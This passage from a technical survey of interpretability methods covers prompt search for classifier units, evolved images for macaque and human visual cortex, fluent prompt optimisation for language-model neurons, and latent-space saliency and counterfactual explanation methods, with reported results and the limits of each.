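With a text-to-image model, one can search over prompts instead. DiffExplainer adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the diffusion model until the resulting images activate the unit. These numbers need not correspond to any words, so the prompt itself does not explain what the unit responds to. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words.

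DEXTER starts with a sentence with missing words. BERT, a language model trained to fill in such gaps, completes the sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image. All three networks stay fixed, and the search changes only a short list of vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence BERT's choice of words. Because that choice is discrete, DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax to let gradients pass through it. The gradients were still too weak after passing through so many networks, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective that steers BERT back towards words that have worked well on average. For prompts with several words, this raised the number of images that activated the target class from about 12 in 100 to about 75 in 100.

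They compared four kinds of prompt on 30 ImageNet classes. In half of these the classifier's annotated features were incidental ones, such as the background, and in the other half they belonged to the object. These are the average numbers of images, out of 100, that activated the class:

| Prompt | Incidental features | Object features |
|---|---|---|
| The class name | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| A description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
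| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For classes where the classifier relies on the object, DEXTER does hardly better than typing the class name. It has more of an advantage for the other classes, where the name doesn't mention what the classifier relies on. Those classes most need an explanation, but with 15 classes and standard deviations of 31 to 41, the size of the advantage is uncertain. For "dog sled", none of the five most active features that DEXTER illustrated showed a sled.

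In a user study, 100 online workers compared the images with heatmaps of the classifier's attention. They more often saw similar content or context in DEXTER's images, and similar shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's. The heatmaps were based on Grad-CAM, so the study measures agreement between two explanations, either of which could be wrong.

A better test is whether the words help to repair a classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. An ordinary classifier for blond hair was only 47.7% accurate on its worst group. They used DEXTER to find words for each class, used CLIP to select matching photographs, and trained a new classifier to do well on every resulting group. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.3%, slightly above the 90.4% of the best rival method, which had used training data to find the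 groups. On Waterbirds, where the background is the misleading cue, DEXTER reached 90.5% and the best rival 92.4%.

DEXTER can also report on a classifier's biases by having a language model caption 50 synthesised images and summarise the captions. For classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties, participants rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. The participants had been told about the bias in the training data, which may have made a report that mentioned it seem more accurate. To check for invented details, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent cue from each report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This check is better evidence than the ratings because it tests the claim on the classifier itself.

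Zhou and colleagues object that many features cannot be put into words. The identity used above makes this precise. Let q be the tilted distribution, and r the best distribution that any prompt can produce with the same average activation. Then r diverges from natural images by exactly KL(r‖q) more than q does. This difference is small if a prompt can describe the feature well, but it may be large for a particular curve or texture without a name. Zhou and colleagues also added a text target to EnergyDPS and increased its influence while the activation stayed between 16 and 18, and the images came to show quite different things. DEXTER therefore suits class scores better than features in middle layers.

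### Tests on real neurons

Neuroscientists can show a neuron an image and count its spikes, but they cannot read its weights to compute a gradient. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) therefore used a genetic algorithm to search the fc6 codes of the same kind of generator. They were looking for images that excite cells in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. In each round, they showed 40 images for a tenth of a second each. They kept the ten best codes unchanged and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the better codes. An experiment ran for up to 250 rounds and took one to three hours.

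Firing in response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. In 25 experiments, the best synthetic and best natural images evoked significantly different responses, and the synthetic image evoked the stronger one in 24 of these. One neuron repeatedly led the search to a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish region with dark spots. When Ponce and colleagues later showed it 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that evoked the strongest responses were of a monkey's head and torso. They also found that the similarity of new images to the evolved ones predicted a neuron's response, evidence of a kind that is often missing for images synthesised for artificial units.

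The choice of generator has a large influence on what such an experiment seems to reveal. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, let the same neurons guide two searches at once. One used the fc6 generator, whose pictures tend to look like textures. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects. These are the numbers of searches that raised a neuron's firing significantly:

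| Brain area | Texture-like generator | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (first visual area) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the first generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass. Both pictures excited the site equally. Someone who had seen only BigGAN's picture might have concluded that the site detects birds, but the pictures shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in BigGAN's. Across all sites, the regions that best accounted for the response overlapped more for two pictures from the same site than for pictures from different sites, although the median correlation was only 0.13. Using two generators is a simple safeguard against such misreadings and would work equally well for artificial units. In the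 artificial networks that Wang and Ponce tested, the texture-like generator reached higher activations in every layer, including the last, so a more realistic generator can miss what excites a unit most.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used activation maximisation without a generator. They used functional MRI to record the brain activity of people watching films, and fitted a linear model to predict that activity from the features of an Inception v3 network. This made the predicted response a differentiable function of the image, and they maximised it using random transformations and the Fourier parameterisation. Images for a face-selective region contained eyes and mouths, which can't have come from a generator, though Inception's training may have contributed to them.

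They then showed the images to people in the scanner. In each of two participants, four of the five target regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for any other region. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. When they made images from four people's data and showed them to four others, the difference was significant in three regions. These comparisons show that the images were selective, but not that they activated the regions more strongly than photographs would.

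### Prompts that excite a unit in a language model

The input of a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token cannot change slightly, so gradient ascent doesn't apply directly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of promising replacements for each token. They then try random replacements from the list, run the model on the resulting prompts and keep the best. For a prompt t of n tokens, the quantity to maximise is

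a(t) + (λ/n) log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt. The second term is the fluency penalty, since an improbable text has a very negative log p(t). Multiplying the formula by n/λ gives log p(t) + (n/λ) a(t), so the search is looking for the peak of a tilted distribution with β = n/λ. The language model has taken the place of the image prior.

No single λ suits every unit, so the method, called EPO, keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. The results range from fluent prompts with weak activations to gibberish with strong ones. In one test, EPO searched for a prompt that did not contain the word "dog" but made the model Pythia-12B predict it as the next token. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" succeeded by a small margin. Its perplexity was 91, meaning that each token was on average as surprising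 as a choice among 91 equally likely ones. The prompt with the largest margin was nonsense with a perplexity of 18,840.

One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Optimising prompts with EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that putting "i.e." and "for example" together activates it even more strongly. Such a combination is rare in ordinary text, so a dataset search would be unlikely to find it. The stronger response suggests that the neuron adds up evidence for several phrases. But Thompson and colleagues note that this describes the neuron only at activations above 5. Many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5, and looking at the strongest prompts doesn't reveal them. The result also depends on the random starting point. Over 60 runs, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

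The most recent work, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), tries to make the search more reliable and applies it to sparse-autoencoder features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Cardoso and colleagues also found that a search's success depends largely on the starting prompt. ADAPT therefore begins without gradients, growing several groups of prompts from likely continuations and insertions. It then improves the prompts with two kinds of replacement, some chosen using the gradient and others because they are likely under the language model. Each group has reserved places that the others can't take, so the search ends with several independent examples for a feature instead of variations on one. The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises during the search, so it doesn't rule out promising but awkward prompts too early.

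Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently outperformed EPO and two methods borrowed from research on attacking language models, on measures that relate a prompt's activation to the feature's activations in a dataset. Searching for one feature's prompt takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, which is practical for a handful of features. Searching for 10,000 would take more than nine days, whereas a single pass through a large body of text can collect examples for all of them.

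## Saliency and counterfactual images in latent space

The latent gradient Jᵀ · ∂f/∂x, which guides activation maximisation through a generator, can also help explain the prediction for an existing image. One first finds a code z whose image G(z) is close to the photograph, using an encoder or a search. A small step of size η along the latent gradient changes the code by η Jᵀ · ∂f/∂x. Since J converts small changes in the code into changes in the image, the image moves by

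Δx = η J Jᵀ · ∂f/∂x

The part of the input gradient perpendicular to the surface of generated images therefore has no effect. Both credit models have a latent gradient of (0.9, 0.1) for gender and income, so both move an applicant in the direction (0.9, 0.1, 0.04).

This is not quite the tangent projection, which gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). The exact projection is J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, which stays the same however the code is scaled. Without the middle factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹, the result depends on the scaling. If the code recorded income in tens, the latent gradient would be (0.9, 1) and the applicant would move in the direction (0.9, 10, 4). Income would then appear to matter far more than gender, although neither the model nor the applicants had changed.

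*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) corrects for this by measuring a step in the code by the change it causes in the image. For a deterministic generator and ordinary pixel distances, the correction amounts to inserting the missing factor. The paper also warns that latent steps without this correction can reach codes unlike any in the training data.

Researchers use generators in three ways to explain predictions for existing images. They fill in a removed region realistically before measuring how its removal affects the prediction, they turn movements in latent space into saliency maps, and they produce counterfactual images, which are changed versions of an input that receive a different prediction.

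### Filling in a removed region

Deletion tests are unreliable partly because a grey or black patch can disturb a network wherever it appears. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replace the removed region with content that fits the rest of the photograph. If v is the visible part and r the removed part, the quantity of interest is

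p(c | v) = average of p(c | v, r) over fillings r drawn from p(r | v)

Chang and colleagues use a generative model to fill in the parts of the image they remove. They search for a small region whose replacement changes the classifier's answer, or for one that is enough to preserve the answer when everything else is replaced. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) adds an inpainting network, which fills holes in pictures, to existing methods such as LIME and sliding-patch occlusion.

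Suppose the network's confidence in "greyhound" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a grey patch covers the book beside the dog, but stays near 0.9 when a generator replaces the book with carpet. Then the grey patch caused the drop, and the network's confidence didn't depend on the book.

Realistic infilling can also make an important region look unimportant. If the mask covers only the greyhound's muzzle, the generator fills it in based on the rest of the dog, probably with another greyhound's muzzle. The network's confidence then hardly changes, even if it relies on the muzzle. Infilling measures what a region adds to what its surroundings already imply, so the result depends on how much of the object the mask covers.

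### Concept saliency maps

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, use the latent space to define what a map should be about. They trained a VAE with a 400-number code on the CelebA photographs, which have labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". For each label, they averaged the codes of photographs with the attribute and subtracted the average for photographs without it. The result is a concept vector z_c. The concept score of an image x is the dot product of this vector with the image's code E(x), and the map is the gradient of the score:

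S(x) = z_c · E(x), M = ∂S/∂x

If smiling faces have an average code of (1.0, 0.2) and other faces have (0.2, 0.1), the concept vector is (0.8, 0.1). A face with the code (0.5, 2) then scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The maps highlighted hats and eyebrows as expected, but the map for the smiling score depended on the backward pass. Guided backpropagation emphasised the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient, which passes a signal back only if its product with the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, emphasised the teeth and cheeks.

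In another experiment, Brocki and Chung added a coloured square to 10,000 photographs and retrained the VAE. The concept score distinguished well between photographs with and without the square, whether it was blue or black. The map highlighted the blue square but missed the black one. Since the score had clearly detected the black square, Brocki and Chung attribute the failure to the gradient calculation.

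A concept saliency map explains the VAE's encoder. It can explain a separate classifier only if one replaces the concept score with that classifier's output. Although the concept comes from latent space, the gradient runs back through the encoder to individual pixels, so the map need not lie in the tangent space.

### Latent shift and the chest X-ray study

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explain a separate classifier by moving the code and watching the image change. They encode an X-ray as z, compute the latent gradient once, and decode a series of shifted codes:

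x′_λ = G(z + λ · ∂f(G(z))/∂z)

A positive λ exaggerates whatever raises the prediction, and a negative λ removes it. Cohen and colleagues choose the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. They then join the images into a short looping video. To get a still map, they take each pixel's largest change from the unshifted reconstruction. If a pixel has the value 0.5 in the reconstruction and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 in three shifted images, its value in the map is 0.2.

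The autoencoder needs no knowledge of the classifier, so one autoencoder can serve many classifiers. The length of its code strongly affects the images. For an enlarged heart, a long code produced spotty changes around the heart, while a shorter one made the heart grow and shrink. When the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. We would expect this from the formula for Δx, because a longer code lets the generator change the image in more directions, including some that matter only to the classifier. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers.

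Cohen and colleagues also compared the maps with areas that experts had marked. Latent shift did about as well as the gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, and no method did consistently well. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, but no method's maps had an average overlap above 0.03. Longer codes gave more overlap with the marked areas even though the videos looked worse, which made them doubt overlap as a measure.

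Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, then judged 240 X-rays in which the classifier had reported a finding. Half of the reports were false alarms. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with the three gradient-based maps and once with the latent-shift video and its map, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. The video raised their confidence in correct reports by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). It did not help them catch errors, as their confidence in false alarms also rose by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant.

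*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks the same results down by finding. For a lung mass, confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct reports and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. In some of these false alarms, the classifier had mistaken a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video showed the port shrinking. A video can convey this mistake more clearly than a bright spot over the port. But lung mass was one of the two findings with the best results out of six, so its figures probably overstate the benefit.

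### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image should differ from the original as little as possible and still receive a different prediction. The usual way to find one is to minimise

ℓ(f(x′), c′) + λ d(x, x′)

The loss ℓ is small when the predictor assigns x′ to the target class c′, d measures the distance from the original, and λ balances the two. A search over pixels usually ends at an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original but receives a different prediction.

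The credit models show why. Suppose the bank approves every score above zero, and a woman with an income of 2 scores −0.7 under both models. Under model B, the smallest change that brings her score to zero lowers her taxes by 0.0006 and raises her income by 0.00024. This change is negligible, and the resulting applicant could not exist. If we instead search over gender and income and let the generator compute the taxes, the smallest change under both models raises gender by 0.77 and income by 0.085. Gender is not really continuous, but the result shows what the decision depends on.

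For images, one therefore minimises the same objective over codes:

ℓ(f(G(z′)), c′) + λ d(G(z), G(z′))

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2023) searches for counterfactuals in the latent space of a normalising flow. Because a flow is exactly invertible, the search starts from the photograph itself, whereas a search with a GAN or an autoencoder starts from an imperfect copy.

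Invertibility also means that J is square and removes no direction completely. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that a small latent step is still equivalent to a gradient step on the data manifold, apart from terms that shrink with the square of the step size. The metric on the manifold is carried over from the latent space. In a well-trained model, moving the code barely changes the image in directions that lead away from realistic images. If J shrinks such a direction to 0.01 of its length, J Jᵀ multiplies that part of the gradient by 0.0001. The part of model B's gradient perpendicular to the data would then shrink from a length of about 1,077 to about 0.11, well below the 0.9 for gender.

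Staying on the manifold does not guarantee a meaningful change. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) found that many images from earlier latent-space methods were on-manifold adversarial examples. It proposes following paths that are short according to a perceptual metric, so that the content changes gradually and visibly. According to Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, invertibility restricts what flows can express, and flow-based methods do not scale well to high resolutions.

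### StylEx: a generator trained with the classifier

A counterfactual that turns a cat into a dog may change the eyes, ears and mouth at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), changes one attribute at a time. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls the generator. Many of these coordinates affect a single visible property, such as the size of the pupils.

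An ordinary GAN may not learn the details that a particular classifier uses, so StylEx includes the classifier in the training. An encoder turns each training image x into a code, the code and the classifier's output for x determine the style coordinates, and the generator produces a reconstruction x′. The training loss has four parts:

- the usual GAN loss, which makes x′ look real;
- a regularisation term that belongs to StyleGAN2;
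- a reconstruction loss, which compares x′ with x in pixels, in perceptual features and in their codes;
- a classifier loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for x′ and x.

The classifier loss penalises a reconstruction that looks right but receives a different prediction.

A procedure called AttFind then looks for the style coordinates that matter for a class, say "dog":

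1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. In each image, change every style coordinate in both directions, one at a time, and record the change in the "dog" logit.
3. Average the changes over the images, and discard any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images for which this one change raised the logit by more than a set threshold.
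6. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or there are enough coordinates.

Suppose there are four cat photographs and the threshold is 2. Enlarging the pupils raises the "dog" logit by 3 in each of the first two photographs, and dropping the ears raises it by 2.5 in the same two. Neither change affects the logit in the last two, where opening the mouth raises it by 2.2 but has no effect in the first two. AttFind selects the pupils first and removes the first two photographs. It then selects the mouth, although the ears had a higher average at the start. The resulting list covers as many images as possible, but it can leave out an attribute with a strong effect.

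StylEx explains the prediction for one photograph either by showing the attributes that individually affect it most or by adding changes one by one until the prediction flips.

The user study compared StylEx with an older way of choosing style coordinates in an ordinary StyleGAN2. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, and had to decide which of two further animations showed the same attribute. A separate test counted how many of 1,000 images changed class when StylEx altered up to ten attributes. These are the results, in percent:

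| Classifier | Users correct, StylEx | Users correct, older method | Images flipped, StylEx | Images flipped, classifier left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Perceived age | 98.3 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 58.2 |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Species of wild cat | – | – | 66.7 | 18.9 |
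| Disease in retinal images | – | – | 100 | 0 |

Training the GAN with the classifier hardly matters for faces, but it is essential for the retinal images, where the signs of disease are small. Without it, the GAN produced only healthy retinas. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flips the class, but changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

Other participants described the attributes in their own words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the most important one in the age classifier. People can evidently recognise the attributes and tell them apart. The participants did not have to predict how the classifier would treat a new photograph, so the study does not measure how well they understood the classifier. But the flip rates come from the classifier itself. Changing a single attribute can also reveal things that a heatmap can't, such as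 whether larger or smaller pupils make an animal look more like a dog to the classifier. A drawback is that every classifier needs its own GAN.

### Guiding a diffusion model

With a diffusion model, one adds noise to the photograph, stopping while its overall layout is still present, then removes the noise while steering towards the target class. Each denoising step combines the same two gradients as *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. The diffusion model supplies the realism term, ∂log p(x)/∂x, and the classifier supplies the class term, ∂log p(c|x)/∂x, usually multiplied by a guidance strength. A further term keeps the result close to the original photograph.

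The difficulty is that x is noisy for most of the process. After t steps of adding noise, the image is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and α_t falls from 1 towards 0. The classifier has not been trained on such images, so its gradient may point towards a pattern that changes the prediction without depicting anything.

DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, avoids this by giving the classifier a clean image at every step. From each noisy image, it runs all the remaining denoising steps, computes the gradient on the result, and uses it to guide one denoising step. Starting from step 60, this takes 1,830 denoising operations (60 + 59 + ... + 1) instead of 60.

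DVCE, from Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues in the same year, estimates the clean image in a single operation. To suppress adversarial patterns, it combines the classifier's gradient with that of a second, adversarially trained classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that the second classifier influences the counterfactuals, which are supposed to explain only the first.

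Farid and colleagues run the diffusion process on an autoencoder's codes. When they searched these codes directly by gradient descent, without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' experience with long codes. An autoencoder that can reproduce every detail of a photograph can also produce adversarial details, so restricting the search to a latent space does not by itself prevent them.

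Farid and colleagues use the diffusion model to filter the classifier's gradient. The model can predict the noise with or without the target class as an input, and the difference between the two predictions indicates what the model associates with the class. At each position in the code, the method measures the angle between this difference and the classifier's gradient, and sets the gradient there to zero if the angle is too large. With a threshold of 45 degrees, a classifier gradient of (1, 0) would be kept if the difference were (0.8, 0.6), at an angle of 37 degrees, but set to zero if the difference were (0, 1), at an angle of 90 degrees.

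They tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Without the filter, 98.4% of the counterfactuals received the target label and the FID was 21.70. With it, 83.1% did and the FID improved to 14.03. DVCE had a similar success rate (84.0%) but a worse FID (23.94). The filter makes the images more realistic, but about one in six then fail to flip the prediction. It may also remove a cue that the classifier uses, if the diffusion model does not associate that cue with the class.

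The counterfactuals did help Farid and colleagues find some errors that they could confirm on real photographs. They took images that the ResNet-50 had misclassified and generated counterfactuals with the correct label. For a young bald eagle, the counterfactual had the white head of an adult. They then collected 50 photographs from the internet for each suspected error. The network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted wooden spoons (often as maracas) and 48% of the closed-toe sandals (as running shoes). Retraining the last layer on half of the photographs reduced the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%. This is better evidence than any score for image quality, because hypotheses drawn from synthetic images were tested on real ones.

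### Masks and smoother gradients

Diffusion models often change parts of a picture that have nothing to do with the prediction. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with masks. At each step, it estimates the clean image in one operation, computes the classifier's gradient on that estimate, and allows changes only where the gradient is largest. For smiles, this is the top 5% of pixels, plus a small margin around them. The remaining pixels continue back towards the original photograph. A second, smaller mask determines which pixels of the clean estimate carry over to the next step. Both masks are recomputed at each step, so they can follow a mouth as it opens.

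Guo and colleagues added the components one at a time when changing smiles in CelebA photographs:

| Version | FID (lower is better) | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| Clean image estimated in one operation, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| The same with guidance eight times as strong | 15.94 | 100% |
| Strong guidance and a fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Strong guidance and adaptive masks (MaskDiME) | 0.71 | 100% |

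MaskDiME is also more than 30 times as fast as DiME. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as cougar and cheetah, it flipped 99.7% to 100% of the predictions, while DiME flipped none.

The FID exaggerates the improvement, because an image that keeps most of its original pixels is bound to resemble real images. A version of the measure that compares the counterfactuals with a separate set of photographs gives 3.29 for MaskDiME and 4.89 for DiME, a much smaller difference. The masks are also gradient maps, so they have the same weaknesses. On BlockMNIST, ordinary gradients highlighted an irrelevant block, so such a mask could allow changes there. If the classifier responds to lighting or skin colour across the whole face, a mask that covers 5% of the pixels will hardly reveal it.

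Zeid and Bender try to improve the gradient instead. They use adversarial training to teach a second network, which has smooth activation functions, to imitate the classifier. They then use the second network's gradients to guide a large pretrained image generator such as Stable Diffusion 3. The generator needs no further training, and the method works at resolutions of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

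Some of the counterfactuals that flipped the original blond-hair classifier's prediction also flipped the prediction of a smoothed classifier. The share was 44.4% with the original classifier's plain gradients, 55.4% with Integrated Gradients, 80.0% with SmoothGrad and 86.7% with the imitation's gradients. The comparison is biased towards the imitation, because the smoothed classifier used as the test had the same kind of training.

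The measure is also a poor guide to whether the counterfactuals are useful for repairing a classifier. Zeid and Bender trained a classifier on photographs in which blond hair mostly went with women, then used counterfactuals to correct it. Only 19.5% of DiME's flips passed the test with the smoothed classifier, compared with all the flips from their own method, yet the repairs eliminated nearly the same share of errors (21.7% with DiME and 21.6% with theirs). On microscope images of tissue, where the hospital was a misleading clue to cancer, however, their method eliminated 47.9% of the errors, compared with 22.2% for the next best method.

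### LeapFactual: removing and restoring the class

Most counterfactual searches stop as soon as the prediction changes, so the result lies just across the classifier's decision boundary and may not look like a member of the new class. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to produce counterfactuals further past the boundary, using only the classifier's outputs and no gradients.

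The method starts from the codes of a VAE or GAN and trains a second model by flow matching. The model learns which way to move a point at each moment so that Gaussian noise gradually turns into the distribution of codes that the classifier assigns to a given class. Running the flow backwards from a code, conditioned on its current class, removes the class information and keeps the rest, such as the handwriting style of a digit. Running it forwards with another class adds that class's features.

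In a simplified one-dimensional case, a code is the sum of a class value and a style value. If the source class is −0.25 and the style is 0.1, the code is −0.15. The backward run removes the source class value, leaving 0.1, and the forward run adds the target class value of 0.25, giving 0.35. Smaller steps in both directions blend the two classes, and an equal blend gives 0.1. LeapFactual takes many small steps and checks the classifier's label after each one. It can then move beyond the boundary by taking further steps in which the forward movement is larger than the backward one, which Cao and colleagues call injection.

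They tested the method on handwritten digits from Morpho-MNIST, with a classifier that is 96.58% accurate. The first row of the table gives the share of counterfactuals that receive the target label. The others give the relative change in properties of the digit, where less is better:

| | Search in latent space | Class-conditional generator | LeapFactual | LeapFactual with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
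| Target label reached | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Slant | 4.37 | 3.46 | 2.50 | 3.31 |
| Thickness | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The latent search often got stuck before it reached the target class, because the gradient became too small. LeapFactual doesn't have this problem, and it preserves the digit's style better than the other two methods. Injection improves accuracy a little but loses much of the advantage in area and slant.

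A second experiment used photographs of ten types of galaxy. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.07% accurate. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to its training set, labelled with their target classes, lowered the accuracy to 79.67%, while adding counterfactuals made with injection raised it to 82.37%. The ordinary counterfactuals, which were just across the boundary, still looked like the original class, so their labels were evidently often wrong.

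That makes injection useful for training, but not necessarily for explanation. Someone looking for the smallest change that would alter a prediction needs the image at the decision boundary, even if it looks unconvincing. For example, a barely altered 7 that is classified as a 9 reveals an error, but injection would replace that image with a more convincing 9.

Because LeapFactual needs only labels, it could also explain people's judgements. Cao and colleagues simulated this with CLIP, which labelled faces from StyleGAN3 as smiling or not. After five blending steps, 70.6% of the faces had the target label, and after 20 steps 99.3% did, with a slight loss of similarity to the original. *CounterFlow* (2026) also uses flow matching for counterfactual images and conditions the flow on the target.

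### From counterfactuals back to attributions

A person can describe the difference between one pair of images, but not between thousands of pairs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, express these differences as numbers. They first produce a counterfactual with a simple search that takes steps along the latent gradient until the output reaches a chosen value, with no distance penalty to tune. Because the search starts at the photograph's latent code and stops as soon as the output reaches that value, the change tends to be moderate, though it is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

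They then need labels for visible attributes, such as lipstick or glasses. For each attribute a, they train a predictor g_a and compute

φ_a = (g_a(x′) − g_a(x)) / (range of g_a)

If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 in the photograph to 0.2 in the counterfactual, lipstick scores −0.7. The CelebA experiments used StyleGAN3 as the generator and a logistic regression for each attribute, fitted to the codes of 10,000 photographs. This takes much less computation than training a network for each attribute.

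To describe the classifier as a whole, they add up each attribute's scores over many photographs, reversing the sign when the counterfactual lowered the classifier's output. Suppose lipstick scores 0.6 when one face becomes "young" and −0.4 when another stops being "young". Reversing the second score gives a total of 1.0, so lipstick consistently goes with youth. An attribute that scores 0.5 both times gets a total of zero. Over 100 counterfactuals per classifier, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes most associated with being young, attractive or female.

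These scores are attributions in a looser sense than those of Integrated Gradients. They belong to named attributes instead of pixels, and they don't add up to the change in the output. They also cover only attributes that someone has labelled. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the change didn't appear in the scores, except perhaps indirectly through "wavy hair". In other cases, StyleGAN3 could not reproduce the original photograph well, so the comparison started from a face with different eyes or hair.

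The scores also don't separate what the classifier responds to from what changes along with it. If the generator adds glasses whenever it makes a face older, glasses get a high score even if the classifier ignores them. To test whether the classifier uses glasses, one would have to add them alone and see whether its output changes.

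## Whether an explanation shows the predictor or the generator

A generated image contains information from two models. The predictor directs the search, and the generator fills in the rest of the image. In the credit example, the smallest change that gets the woman approved raises gender by 0.77 and income by 0.085, and the generator then adds 0.034 to her taxes. Model A gives taxes a weight of zero, but someone comparing the two applicants could not tell that the change in taxes came from the generator.

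### Realistic inputs and hidden cues

The argument for using a generator is that predictors work on real inputs, so few people need to know about a bank's model misbehaving only for applicants who cannot exist. Restricting explanations to realistic inputs can also make them more useful. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that should have judged the brightness of a square but had learned to use the background. They retrained it using a simulated user, who saw counterfactual images and knew the correct answers. Retraining eliminated 93.4% of the classifier's errors when a diffusion model kept the search for counterfactuals on realistic images, and 32.8% without that constraint.

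However, a predictor may rely on something that a realistic-looking image leaves out. Real photographs contain sensor noise, compression artefacts and traces of a particular scanner, which a generator may never learn to reproduce. These cues do occur in use, so the argument about impossible applicants doesn't justify leaving them out. Bender and colleagues care more about whether a counterfactual reveals the features a classifier uses than about whether it looks good.

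### Cues the generator cannot draw

The retinal images in *Explaining in Style* (2021) are the clearest case. The classifier was at least 95% accurate on real photographs, so it could evidently detect the disease. But the GAN trained without the classifier generated only healthy retinas, and someone who had only that GAN might have concluded that the classifier responded to nothing visible.

People may not notice such a failure, because the attributes a generator offers can look sensible. For the leaf classifier, participants recognised an older method's attributes about as reliably as StylEx's, but changing the older method's attributes flipped only 14.6% of the predictions, far fewer than with StylEx.

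Training the generator with the classifier has its own risk, because the loss also rewards invisible patterns that happen to reproduce the classifier's output. In the leaf and retina images, the top attributes matched known signs of disease, which suggests that the generator had learned more meaningful features.

### Attributes the generator adds

When Bender and colleagues searched for counterfactuals to "blond", some had darker hair and others had a beard. The classifier may have learned that bearded people are rarely blond, or the generator may have added the beard because beards and blond hair rarely occur together in its training photographs. Farid and colleagues warn that the social biases of a diffusion model can mislead people in this way.

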